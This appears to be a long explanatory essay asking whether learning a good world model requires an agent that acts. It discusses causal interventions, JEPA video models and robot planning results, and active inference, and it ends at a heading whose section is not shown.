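# Does learning a good world model require an agent that acts in the world?

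## What a world model is, and four things "acting" can mean

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of the world changes over time. It may use a few seconds of a robot's camera feed to predict the next few, or a jet engine's sensor readings to predict the temperature an hour from now. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) traces world models back to this proposal. Control engineers have used predictive models since the 1960s, as have researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The scale has changed, and developers now train such models on very large collections of video, most of which include no record of what anyone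 was doing or why.

Researchers disagree about whether a system must act to learn a good world model. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the company AMI Labs, expects a machine to learn most of its world model by watching. Researchers in active inference (a theory from neuroscience on which perception and action both serve to keep surprise low) and in learning from experience hold that a learner must act for itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that has no goals. The disagreement matters for safety because if only agents, meaning systems that select actions in pursuit of goals, can learn good world models, then a safe predictor without goals cannot be capable.

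### Three standards for a good world model

There is no agreed definition of a world model beyond "it predicts change". In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of things called world models, from video generators to engines for making synthetic training data, and distinguish a broad and a narrow reading of the term. On the broad reading, a system counts as a world model if it can forecast or generate what happens next, either as images or in a more compact form. On the narrow reading, it must take a candidate action as input and predict what follows, which makes it an action-conditioned model. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) gives a more precise version of the narrow reading, in which a world model is a causal model that receives an observation of a system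 and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines the term more broadly, to include any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

The broad definition of a world model is a better starting point for asking whether learning requires action. The narrow definition includes sensitivity to actions, which makes it easy to mistake a consequence of the definition for a finding about learning. The broad definition still needs a limit, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) sets it at change over time. Under that limit, a network that turns a single photograph into a list of objects is not a world model, though it may provide input to one.

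A world model is also different from a planner, which uses a model's predictions to search for the actions that best reach a goal. The two are easy to confuse because they are often part of the same system. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather emulator, which can simulate the atmosphere many steps ahead without containing a planner.

How good is a given model, then? There are three things to test, and they come apart.

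One test of a world model is whether it predicts what an observer will see next. An evaluator hides the end of a recording and compares it with the model's continuation. The continuation must be consistent as well as good-looking. When the camera swings back, the wall has to be where it was, and a cup that passed behind a box has to come out the other side as the same cup. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, call a model that passes this test "plausible". They want its error reported as a curve over the length of the prediction, because a single average doesn't show when the prediction starts to drift.

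An evaluator can also test whether a model predicts what would follow an intervention. The evaluator picks one starting point and two courses of action that lead to different results. The model must predict different results, and the difference must match what happens when somebody carries out the actions. Wang and colleagues reserve the word "controllable" for models that pass this test, and they don't accept a different-looking clip from a changed prompt as evidence of passing.

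The last standard is successful control. A model meets it if the same controller, on the same computing budget, gets better results with the model than without it. Any improvement that matters for the task counts, such as more cups picked up or fewer collisions.

Wang and colleagues arrange these as a ladder on which each rung presupposes the one below. The ladder seems right as a checklist but too neat as a description of how models behave, and they allow that a system may do well at a task while its lower rungs remain untested. Yu and colleagues review older reinforcement learning research, which found that a model's accuracy at predicting the next step often has little correlation with how well a controller performs when it relies on the model. A model that is accurate only where the task needs it can support excellent control and be very inaccurate about everything else. The reverse failure,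 in which a model is accurate on average but leads to poor control, is worse. A planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic, and raising the average accuracy does not remove them. Researchers who disagree about whether a model learned from video can be good may therefore be applying different standards.

### Seeing and doing

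A small example shows the difference between predicting what comes next and predicting the result of an intervention. In a certain town, it rains on 30% of days. Umbrellas are open on 90% of rainy days and on 10% of dry ones (some people use them for shade). The ground is wet only when it rains.

Suppose somebody looks out of the window and sees an open umbrella. Out of 100 days, 34 have an open umbrella, 27 with rain and 7 without. The ground is wet on 27 of those 34 days, so the probability that it is wet now is 27/34, or about 79%.

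Now suppose the same person ignores the sky, tosses a coin each morning, and opens an umbrella on heads. The ground is wet on 30% of the days when the coin lands heads, the same as on other days, because the coin has nothing to do with the weather and the umbrella doesn't affect the ground.

| 100 days | Rain, wet ground | No rain, dry ground | Share with wet ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide; umbrella open | 27 | 7 | 79% |
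| People decide; umbrella closed | 3 | 63 | 5% |
| Coin decides; umbrella open | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Coin decides; umbrella closed | 15 | 35 | 30% |

The standard notation for the difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he writes P(y | x) for the probability of y once we have seen x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability once we have set x ourselves. In the town, P(wet | open) = 0.79 and P(wet | do(open)) = 0.30.

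The do() stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, independently of its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as replacing one equation in a system and leaving the rest alone. Ordinarily the weather determines whether umbrellas are open. The coin toss replaces that rule but leaves unchanged the rule that rain wets the ground. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the intervention removes the arrows that point to the umbrella.

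The 79% and 30% figures differ because of confounding, which occurs when a hidden common cause makes two things go together though neither causes the other. For example, rain makes people open umbrellas and also wets the ground. If someone sees only the umbrellas and the wet ground, the rain is the confounder.

The same problem can arise in machines. Suppose a developer trains a model on years of footage from a camera that shows umbrellas and pavement but no sky. The model learns the 79% and the 5%, since no other numbers would predict the footage better. Then somebody attaches a planner and gives it the goal of wetting the ground. The planner compares 79% with 5% and opens umbrellas, which does not wet the ground. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes the same problem in current systems: training fits a model to what happened next in the logs, but planning depends on what would happen under one action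 rather than another, and when a hidden cause affects both the logged action and the outcome, the error on the logs does not reveal the problem.

More footage of the same sort would not help, but footage that also showed the sky might. If we assume that rain is the only common cause of umbrellas and wet ground, we can take the chance of wet ground on rainy and dry days separately, weight each by how often such days occur, and get 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3 without tossing a coin. There are theorems about how far this method extends. The example shows only that predicting well is different from knowing the effects of actions.

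### Four claims about acting

"The learner must act" sounds like one claim. It can mean any of four, and each asks for more than the one before it:

1. The training data must contain recorded actions. Beside what happened, somebody has written down what was done.
2. Some of those actions must be interventions.
3. The learner must choose the interventions itself, while it is learning.
4. The learner must choose them in pursuit of goals, which is to say because they lead to a state of the world that it prefers.

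An argument for any of these leaves the next one open. A balcony of tomatoes is enough to see why.

Ana wants to know what watering does to her neighbour's tomato plants. She photographs them from across the street every morning and never sees the watering can. She can learn a fair amount like this, for instance that plants which droop in the evening usually stand up again by breakfast. But the neighbour waters on four evenings out of five, and her prediction has this habit baked into it. Any predictor with no input for the action is in the same position. Its forecast is an average over what people tend to do:

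P(next | past) = Σₐ P(a | past) · P(next | past, a)

where a runs over the possible actions. From the average alone Ana cannot work out what an unwatered night would do, unless something in the photographs gives the watering away. That is the case for wanting recorded actions.

So the neighbour lends her a diary that lists which pots got water on which evening. She now has recorded actions, but they mislead her. The neighbour gives most of the water to plants that look ill, and ill plants die more often, so watering is correlated with death in the diary. The plants' health is the confounder, as the rain was in the town. Logs of human driving have the same weakness. A driver may brake for something the car's cameras missed, so the braking is evidence about the road as well as a cause of what happens next. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that predicting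 from a logged action is equivalent to predicting from an intervention only when the action carries no information about the world beyond what the recorded history contains.

Giving the model an input for the action does not help much. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that this brings a model's form closer to Pearl's do(), but concedes that a model with the right form can still learn spurious correlations if its training data are purely observational. Ana could use the diary to fill in a table with columns for "water" and "no water", and every entry could still be wrong.

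The neighbour agrees to toss a coin over each pot. The diary now records interventions, though Ana has only read it. In medical trials, a coin flip likewise decides who gets the drug, so a statistician who has never met a patient can learn what the drug does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is any process with the right causal history, human or not, which is why scientists speak of natural experiments. A burst pipe that cut off water to an arbitrary half of the street's balconies would be as useful to Ana as the coin. In machine learning, *JEPA-Anything* (2026) tests a model on a simplified game of Pong without having it select any moves. Instead, the experimenters change some feature of the game between two frames and supply a label for what they changed.

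Ana is still a passive learner when she learns from the coin-toss diary. Passive learning means learning from data whose collection the learner did not influence, and that data can be full of experiments. Pearl uses "passive" in a different sense. When he writes that no quantity of passive observation can by itself yield the effects of interventions, he means observation of a world in which nobody intervenes. His warning therefore applies to the first diary but not to the coin-toss diary. He also remarks that children learn the effects of interventions by playful manipulation, but a learner can also get such data from a record like the coin-toss diary.

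One reason for Ana to choose for herself is coverage, which is how fully a dataset samples the situations and actions she will later ask about. The neighbour never pours more than a litre, so the diary contains nothing about two litres, even if the coin is fair. Another reason is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about competing theories from seeing an experiment's result. If Ana suspects either thirst or root rot, she will learn most from the pot where the two theories predict opposite outcomes, but most coin tosses would be used on other pots. Both are reasons to want the right data, or to want them sooner, but they don't show that Ana has to pick the pots herself.

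Choosing for oneself does not guarantee an intervention, either. In the encyclopedia's example, an experimenter freely sets the needle of a barometer by hand after checking the real air pressure. The needle still predicts storms but does not cause them. If Ana sends over a list of pots to water and picks the healthy-looking ones, she recreates the bias in the neighbour's first diary, but in the opposite direction. Unlike a reader of other people's diaries, though, she can write down what she looked at before she chose. Yu and colleagues point out that when a log captures all the information the controller had, as it does in a fully instrumented simulator, conditioning on that log is enough to recover the effects of the actions, at least where the data cover them. Someone else's log would also be enough if it were complete.

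So far Ana has not needed to care about tomatoes. She can choose pots purely for what she will learn from them, even if half the plants die. People disagree about whether wanting to know is already a goal, and the answer depends on how one defines an agent. In the sense of the fourth claim, which requires a preferred state of the world, she has no goal. If she is given a share of the crop, she gains one, because she now waters to get ripe fruit. Most of her data then come from the amounts of water that work, and she has little data on other amounts. Chu and colleagues count this as a benefit of experience that agents generate, since it makes a model more accurate in the regions where decisions are made. But it also reduces coverage, so Ana will know less about drought.

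These claims have very different consequences for a predictor without goals. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe learns from a fixed dataset, which can hold as many recorded actions and coin tosses as people choose to include. If the learner has to choose its own experiments, the design is in some difficulty, because something other than the Predictor must choose them well enough. The design fails if the learner must have goals in the world before it can model the world.

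## LeCun's view: learn mostly by watching, then add actions

LeCun agrees that a machine has to know what actions do, but he thinks it can learn this from a much smaller amount of data, added after it has learned by watching. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) asks how machines could learn to represent the world, to predict and even to act "largely by observation". According to a wiki summary of the paper, a machine should keep trial and error to a minimum because acting in the real world is expensive and dangerous.

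The machine LeCun has in mind is still an agent. His paper's abstract, which Benzon posted to the forum LessWrong in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an architecture for "autonomous intelligent agents". The architecture combines a configurable world model with behaviour driven by intrinsic motivation, and it makes predictions at several levels of abstraction and over several time scales. So LeCun's view concerns where a world model gets its knowledge, and he is not arguing for machines without goals.

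LeCun now argues for this view from AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta in late 2025. It has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He gave his fullest recent account of the view in a keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV in September 2026. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published an edited version as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

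One of LeCun's arguments is about infants. Babies follow faces almost from birth, and within a few months they know that a hidden object still exists. They don't expect an unsupported object to fall until about nine months. LeCun says they learn much of this by observation. He mentions that psychologists of motor control insist babies interact with the world all the time, and replies that before three months a baby can barely affect the world, since it waves its arms and hardly ever grasps anything. That is a fair reply for object permanence, but it doesn't apply to gravity, which on his own timetable babies learn about six months later.

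Another argument is that text is too thin. The public text of the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) of two or three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, and a person would need 400,000 years to read it. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each of which carries about one byte per second. If the child is awake for eleven hours a day, that makes 16,000 hours by the age of four, and

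2,000,000 × 1 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

(雷峰网 prints 60,000 waking hours, which is more than four years contain; 16,000 gives LeCun's total.) *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made the same comparison in Paris in July. The calculation shows that visual data are plentiful, but not how much anyone can learn from them by watching alone, because consecutive moments of video are nearly identical and a child partly decides what to look at.

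The remaining argument is about planning. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese article on world models, quotes LeCun as doubting that a system would count as an agent if it can't foresee the consequences of its own actions. LeCun adds that the way to give it foresight is to let it observe the world and learn how the world works. This second claim is disputed because a model trained only on video has no input for actions until somebody adds one.

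### Watching a million hours of video

LeCun and his former colleagues at Meta tried this approach on a large scale in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which first trained a model on video alone and only then gave it data about actions. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's name for a model that predicts a compressed description of what is missing from its input rather than the pixels themselves. To explain why, he gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, which can't be determined from the current frame. A model that has to predict pixels uses capacity on details like this, or on the position of every leaf on a tree.

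Training works like this. The program cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels wide, and removes many of them. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, their representation. A second network, the predictor, then has to work out the representation of the missing blocks. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

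where x is the clip with holes, y is the clip itself, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ tells the predictor where the holes are. The bars with the subscript 1 mean "add up the absolute differences". Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's, and sg means that training does not adjust the target directly. Without these two precautions, the encoder could get a perfect score by giving every video in the world the same description.

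The video totaled over a million hours, most of it from YouTube, and the largest encoder had a billion parameters. The videos often show people acting, but the training used no record of their actions.

The model learns something about human behaviour this way. Assran and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of it to predict what a cook would do one second later. The right answer was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, against 27.6% for the best earlier system. But this is a forecast of what cooks usually do, like Ana's forecast for tomato plants that her neighbour usually waters. Assran and colleagues say that the model's predictions at this stage do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions.

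### What watching teaches about physics

Researchers can test how much physics a model has learned from video before adding any actions. Psychologists test babies by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible, and measuring how long they look at each. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out again in one scene but never reappear in the other. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They measured prediction error instead of looking time. The model predicts the representation of the next few frames, and the video with the larger error is scored as the impossible one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

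V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Networks with random weights scored near chance. A model trained on only 128 hours of unique video, about what a baby sees in a week or two, still scored over 70% on every property tested in that comparison. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. Training on tutorials, such as cooking videos, worked well, but a model trained only on short clips of people throwing or uncovering things scored almost at chance.

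V-JEPA did well on properties of single objects, such as continuing to exist, but was close to chance on solidity and collisions, which involve one object acting on another. Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, suggest that collisions may be rare in the training video, or that the clips of three or four seconds may be too short. They also note that V-JEPA "predicts the future only as an observer", and that an agent may have to interact with objects to learn about interactions. The last point is a notable concession from LeCun's own group, although the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

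The high score on IntPhys did not carry over to a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 videos have realistic lighting, longer periods in which objects are out of sight and, in many scenes, a moving camera. They come in sets of four, in which the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight ahead on a clear path but not through bricks.

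| Accuracy | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Even these figures overstate how well the models did, since Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run on the main set. V-JEPA 2 learned from far more video than V-JEPA but scored only a few points higher.

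A model could hold the relevant information without its prediction error showing it, and IntPhys 2 also demands a longer memory than these models have. But the information is hard to find in the models' internal representations as well. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers directly on those of several models, including V-JEPA 2, and they scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. Prediction error may also overstate what a model has learned. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that a model can pick the right video even if its error comes from an unrelated part of the picture, and proposes checking whether the error rises where and when the violation takes place. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a newer JEPA trained from raw pixels, the error did rise in the frames where an object jumped to a random location, but this is a crude violation and was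 tested only in three simple simulated settings.

Perhaps the models are trained on the wrong video. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras on the heads of three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance, and a version of V-JEPA 2 scored 52% in the same comparison. They suggest that children may learn physics by relating their own movements to what they see, and that models may need data on actions and motion. This may well be right, but their experiment didn't test it, because none of the models they compared had such data. It does show that a few hundred hours of video from a child's viewpoint weren't enough to fix this kind of model's poor performance, though the children had seen far more than the cameras recorded.

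All of these tests measure how well a model predicts what an observer will see next, and a model that only watches should do its best on tests of this kind. So far, these models have learned from watching to understand hidden and persisting objects in simple scenes, but they understand rather little in realistic ones.

### Adding 62 hours of a robot arm

Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder's weights and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on top of the encoder. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The training data came from DROID, a public collection of recordings in which people operate a Franka robot arm at a table by remote control. The researchers used under 62 hours of four-second clips from about 23,000 attempts, including failed ones, and left out all information about what the operator was trying to do and whether it worked.

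Each frame comes with seven numbers for the arm's state: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The "action" is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, so the model learns from how the arm moved, which may differ from what the operator commanded. If an operator told the arm to move ten centimetres and it hit a wall after two, the recorded action would be two centimetres.

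A clip has 16 frames, so there are 15 steps to predict. Write zₖ for the encoder's representation of frame k, sₖ for the arm's state and aₖ for the action. The training loss has two terms, which the researchers add together:

L(teacher forcing) = (1/15) Σₖ ‖P(a₁, s₁, z₁, …, aₖ, sₖ, zₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁

L(rollout) = ‖P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁

In the teacher-forcing term, the predictor gets the true frames so far and predicts the next one. In the rollout term, it gets only the first frame and two actions, and uses its own prediction of the second frame to predict the third. A planner will later use the model in this second way, and a model trained only on true frames tends to predict poorly when its input contains its own errors.

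The predictor contains no goal. To make the robot do something, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a representation z_g. The planner then looks for actions â that minimise

energy(â) = ‖P(â; sₖ, zₖ) − z_g‖₁

which is the distance between where the model predicts the actions will lead and the goal. It searches with the cross-entropy method, a way of improving random guesses:

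1. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences at random, from a bell curve centred on "don't move".
2. Have the model predict the result of each candidate, and compute its energy.
3. Keep the best candidates, and shift and reshape the bell curve to fit them.
4. Go back to the first step. After several rounds, take the centre of the curve as the plan.
5. Carry out only the first action of the plan, take a new picture, and start again.

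In the timed tests, the planner used 800 candidates and ten rounds, planned one action ahead, and took 16 seconds per action. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the data covers few longer ones.

Planning again after every action hides a good deal of error. In one example, the hand had to move 10 centimetres to match the goal photograph, but the energy was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction. This error hardly matters for reaching, since the robot can look again and make another move.

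### The robot trials

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded behaviour and doesn't plan. Octo had already learned from over a million robot recordings before they trained it further on all of DROID.

| Success rate, average of two labs | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
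|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the figures are rough. Oddly, the system did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though the first task requires the second. The tasks used different goal images, which seems to have affected the results. Still, the overall advantage over Octo is too large to be luck, and V-JEPA 2-AC had far less robot data.

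The researchers also trained Cosmos, a video generator already trained on 20 million hours of video, on DROID's actions and used it to plan. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, Cosmos reached target positions in 80% of trials but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. The extra video gave Cosmos no advantage, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Cosmos took four minutes per action even with 80 candidates instead of 800, so a poorer search may explain some of the gap.

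V-JEPA 2-AC has considerable limits. It has to infer from the picture which way "left" or "forward" is for the arm, and the robot's base is often out of view, so the researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Its errors add up when it predicts many steps ahead, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The researchers therefore broke pick-and-place tasks into parts for it, adding photographs of the object in the gripper and the object near its destination to the photograph of the final goal. The model worked toward the first photograph for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four.

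### Who moved the arm

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from 62 hours of recordings in which people chose all the robots' actions, and the researchers collected no training data on the robots they tested it on. The model never acted while it was learning, and afterwards it acted only through a planner that searched for actions. This makes it good evidence that a learner needs recorded actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) summarises another study of JEPA planners that likewise attributes their success to combining action inputs with prediction in representation space. But V-JEPA 2-AC is a counterexample to the stronger claim that a learner must choose its own actions, at least for tasks with cups and boxes on a table. It doesn't show whether a robot that chose its own movements could have learned from fewer hours of data.

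It is less clear whether the recorded actions count as interventions. DROID's operators did what seemed sensible given the scene, rather than tossing a coin like Ana's neighbour. This makes little difference when the arm moves through empty space, because where the hand ends up depends almost entirely on the movement. It can matter more when the gripper touches an object. An operator may be able to judge how far away a cup is, while the model has one camera and no direct measure of depth. If operators close the gripper mostly when the cup is already between the fingers, closing will usually go with holding in the data, and a planner may come to expect that closing the gripper is enough to hold the cup. The failed attempts in the data should reduce this problem. The low score for grasping boxes would fit such a mistake, but Assran and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that the fingers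 must open to just the right width.

### More action data in 2026

Meta's next model in this line learns from much more recorded action and needs less human help to plan. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The datasets contain 6,692 hours of recorded actions, about a hundred times what V-JEPA 2-AC had. The planner gets one photograph of the final state and no sub-goals. On a real Franka arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking and placing. The last figure is far below V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% and 65%. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the earlier system seems to have relied on its intermediate photographs for much of the planning.

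RoboJEPA still builds on what was learned by watching. Its frozen encoder comes from V-JEPA 2.1, a revision that, according to *OmniRAS* (2026), adds a training signal for every block of the video and at several depths of the network. Zholus and colleagues found that with the older V-JEPA 2 encoder, making the predictor larger did not improve it predictably. So what a model can learn about actions depends on what its encoder has learned from video, as LeCun would expect. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) goes further and tries training the predictor, as well as the encoder, on video without actions.

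In simulation, as training increased, the RoboJEPA models first learned to move the arm, then to move it while holding something, then to get around an obstacle, and finally to push an object to a target. No model managed to push an object to a target with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations of training. The V-JEPA trained only by watching was also weakest on how one object affects another. Recorded actions seem to help with this, but RoboJEPA needed a great many of them. All of those recordings came from people operating robots or from other control programs, and none from RoboJEPA itself.

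## The view that a learner must act for itself

Several groups of researchers think that a learner has to choose its own actions, which RoboJEPA does not do. The most developed version is active inference, a theory that grew out of the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. Other versions come from perception research and reinforcement learning.

### Two ways to be less surprised

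An animal stays alive only within a narrow range of conditions, such as a body temperature near 37°C. Active inference treats departures from that range as "surprising" in a technical sense. The surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability of o under the animal's own model. An observation with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6.

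To work out P(o), the animal would have to add up every hidden state of the world that might have produced o, which usually takes too much computation. In the theory it relies on an upper bound instead, the variational free energy. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* gives the formula as

F = KL[Q(x) ‖ P(x | o)] − ln P(o)

Here x is the hidden state, Q(x) is what the animal currently believes about it, and P(x | o) is what a perfect reasoner with the same model would believe after seeing o. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two beliefs are. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprise.

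The animal can lower the first term by revising its beliefs. That does nothing to the second term, because the animal has already sensed o. To lower the second, it has to act, so that it senses something its model finds more probable. (Over a longer time it can also change the model.)

*Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a simulated one-jointed finger. In one run, the finger starts upright but the system believes it is horizontal. The system can't move the finger, and its belief becomes correct after about 100 steps. In another run, the belief starts out correct, but the system also has a standing prediction that the finger is horizontal. The finger moves until the prediction comes true, so the prediction works as a goal. In the last run, the system has the same standing prediction but can't move the finger, and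 its belief settles halfway between the finger's actual position and the goal position.

That last run counts against the view that wanting things makes a model more accurate. An agent that stores its preferences as predictions gets the world wrong when it can't act on them. This may be acceptable in an animal, which usually can act, but it is a poor design for a system built only to predict. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves say that the brain learns its models to interact with the world, and not, or not only, to understand it.

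### A maze with a cue

To choose an action, an agent has to compare futures it hasn't seen. In active inference it scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and favours plans with a low score. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, write this in several ways. In the most useful one for this purpose, G is approximately

G(π) ≈ −E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))] − E[ln P(o)]

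where π is the plan, s the hidden state, o a future observation and E an average over what the agent expects to observe. The first average is the information gain from the observation. The second measures preference, since P(o) is now high for the outcomes the agent wants. A good plan is one for which the two averages add up to a large number.

The standard example is a T-shaped maze. A mouse starts at the junction. Cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and a cue at the bottom of the stem shows which. The mouse has two moves and can't leave an arm after entering it. In Sajid and colleagues' version, the correct arm gives a reward 98% of the time and the wrong arm 2% of the time. The mouse's preference is +6 for a reward, −6 for the bad outcome in an arm, and 0 for everything else. These preferences are natural logarithms of probabilities, so information has to be measured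 in the same units, in which one bit is 0.693.

The cue settles a fifty-fifty question, so it is worth 0.693. Entering an arm is worth slightly less, because a reward there is only 98% reliable as a sign of where the cheese is:

0.693 − (−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02) = 0.693 − 0.098 = 0.595.

Suppose the mouse looks only one move ahead.

| Move | Information gain | Expected preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
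| First: wait at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First: enter either arm | 0.595 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 | 0.595 |
| First: visit the cue | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After the cue points left: enter the left arm | 0 | 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76 | 5.76 |
| After the cue points left: enter the right arm | 0 | −5.76 | −5.76 |
| After the cue points left: stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-scoring moves take the mouse to the cue and then to the cheese. On the first move, visiting the cue scores only slightly higher than walking into an arm, because walking into an arm is also a good way to find out where the cheese is, and a mouse that looks one move ahead doesn't consider that it would be stuck there. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, the agent that used the full score visited the cue and then fetched the cheese in all 50 trials. An agent that used only the preference term was as likely to wait at the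 junction as to visit the cue.

An agent with goals and enough foresight will seek information that helps it reach them, even without a separate term that rewards information. If the mouse considers both moves together, and allows for what it will know by the second, then visiting the cue first is worth 5.76 on preferences alone, while going straight to an arm is worth nothing. *Active Inference* (2026), which uses the maze to compare kinds of agent, limits them to one step of planning so that they can't solve it by looking ahead. The separate term matters when the information's benefit lies further ahead than the agent can plan, or when the information doesn't help the agent reach its goals.

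The information term can change behaviour a good deal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes a continuous maze in which the mouse's sensor is sharp only near the cue. When the cue lies away from the route to the favoured arm, only an agent with the term prefers to head towards the cue. The term's effect also depends on its exact formula. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examines a version that many later systems adopted, and finds a case in which it turns strongly negative, which true information gain never does, and no longer promotes exploration.

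### What remains when nothing is preferred

If an agent likes every outcome equally, the preference column is the same for every move, so only information gain distinguishes the moves. Sajid and colleagues also simulated this agent. It went to the cue, learned where the cheese was, and then stayed there or went back to the junction. It never fetched the cheese, because it had nothing more to learn.

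With flat preferences, active inference becomes optimal Bayesian design, the statistical theory of choosing experiments for the information they will provide. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar distinction. In its account, the process fits beliefs to the world, and if the agent has preferences, it also leads the agent to bring about the conditions it prefers.

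In the mathematics of active inference, then, the part of action that improves a model is separate from the pursuit of goals. Ana likewise chose tomato pots purely for what she could learn from them. The formula for information gain also doesn't depend on who walks down to the cue. If somebody else reads it and reports back honestly, the mouse learns just as much. This matters for experiments that a model chooses and people carry out.

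### The dark room

An animal that tries to avoid surprise might be expected to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) acknowledges that seeking what one expects may seem to rule out exploration, and suggests that random searching could make up for this.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on the animal's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, evolution and experience have given most animals a model in which they are fed, watered and not shut up in the dark, so a dark room would greatly surprise them. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in 2020 that replies like this make the theory empty, because one can say that an animal expected to do whatever it does.

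Seth, Millidge and colleagues answered them in *Curious Inferences* with expected free energy. Leaving the room increases prediction error for a while, but the animal learns things that reduce it later. They say that this curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics, but that is doubtful, because Millidge and two of the same colleagues found in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) that the most natural way to extend free energy into the future discourages exploration. Curiosity therefore looks more like something theorists chose to add than a consequence of avoiding surprise, though they may still be right to add it.

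A learner that controls its own input can improve its score by arranging to see duller things, and it needs curiosity partly to counteract that incentive. A passive learner doesn't have this problem, because people decide what goes into its training data.

### Is the theory too general to test?

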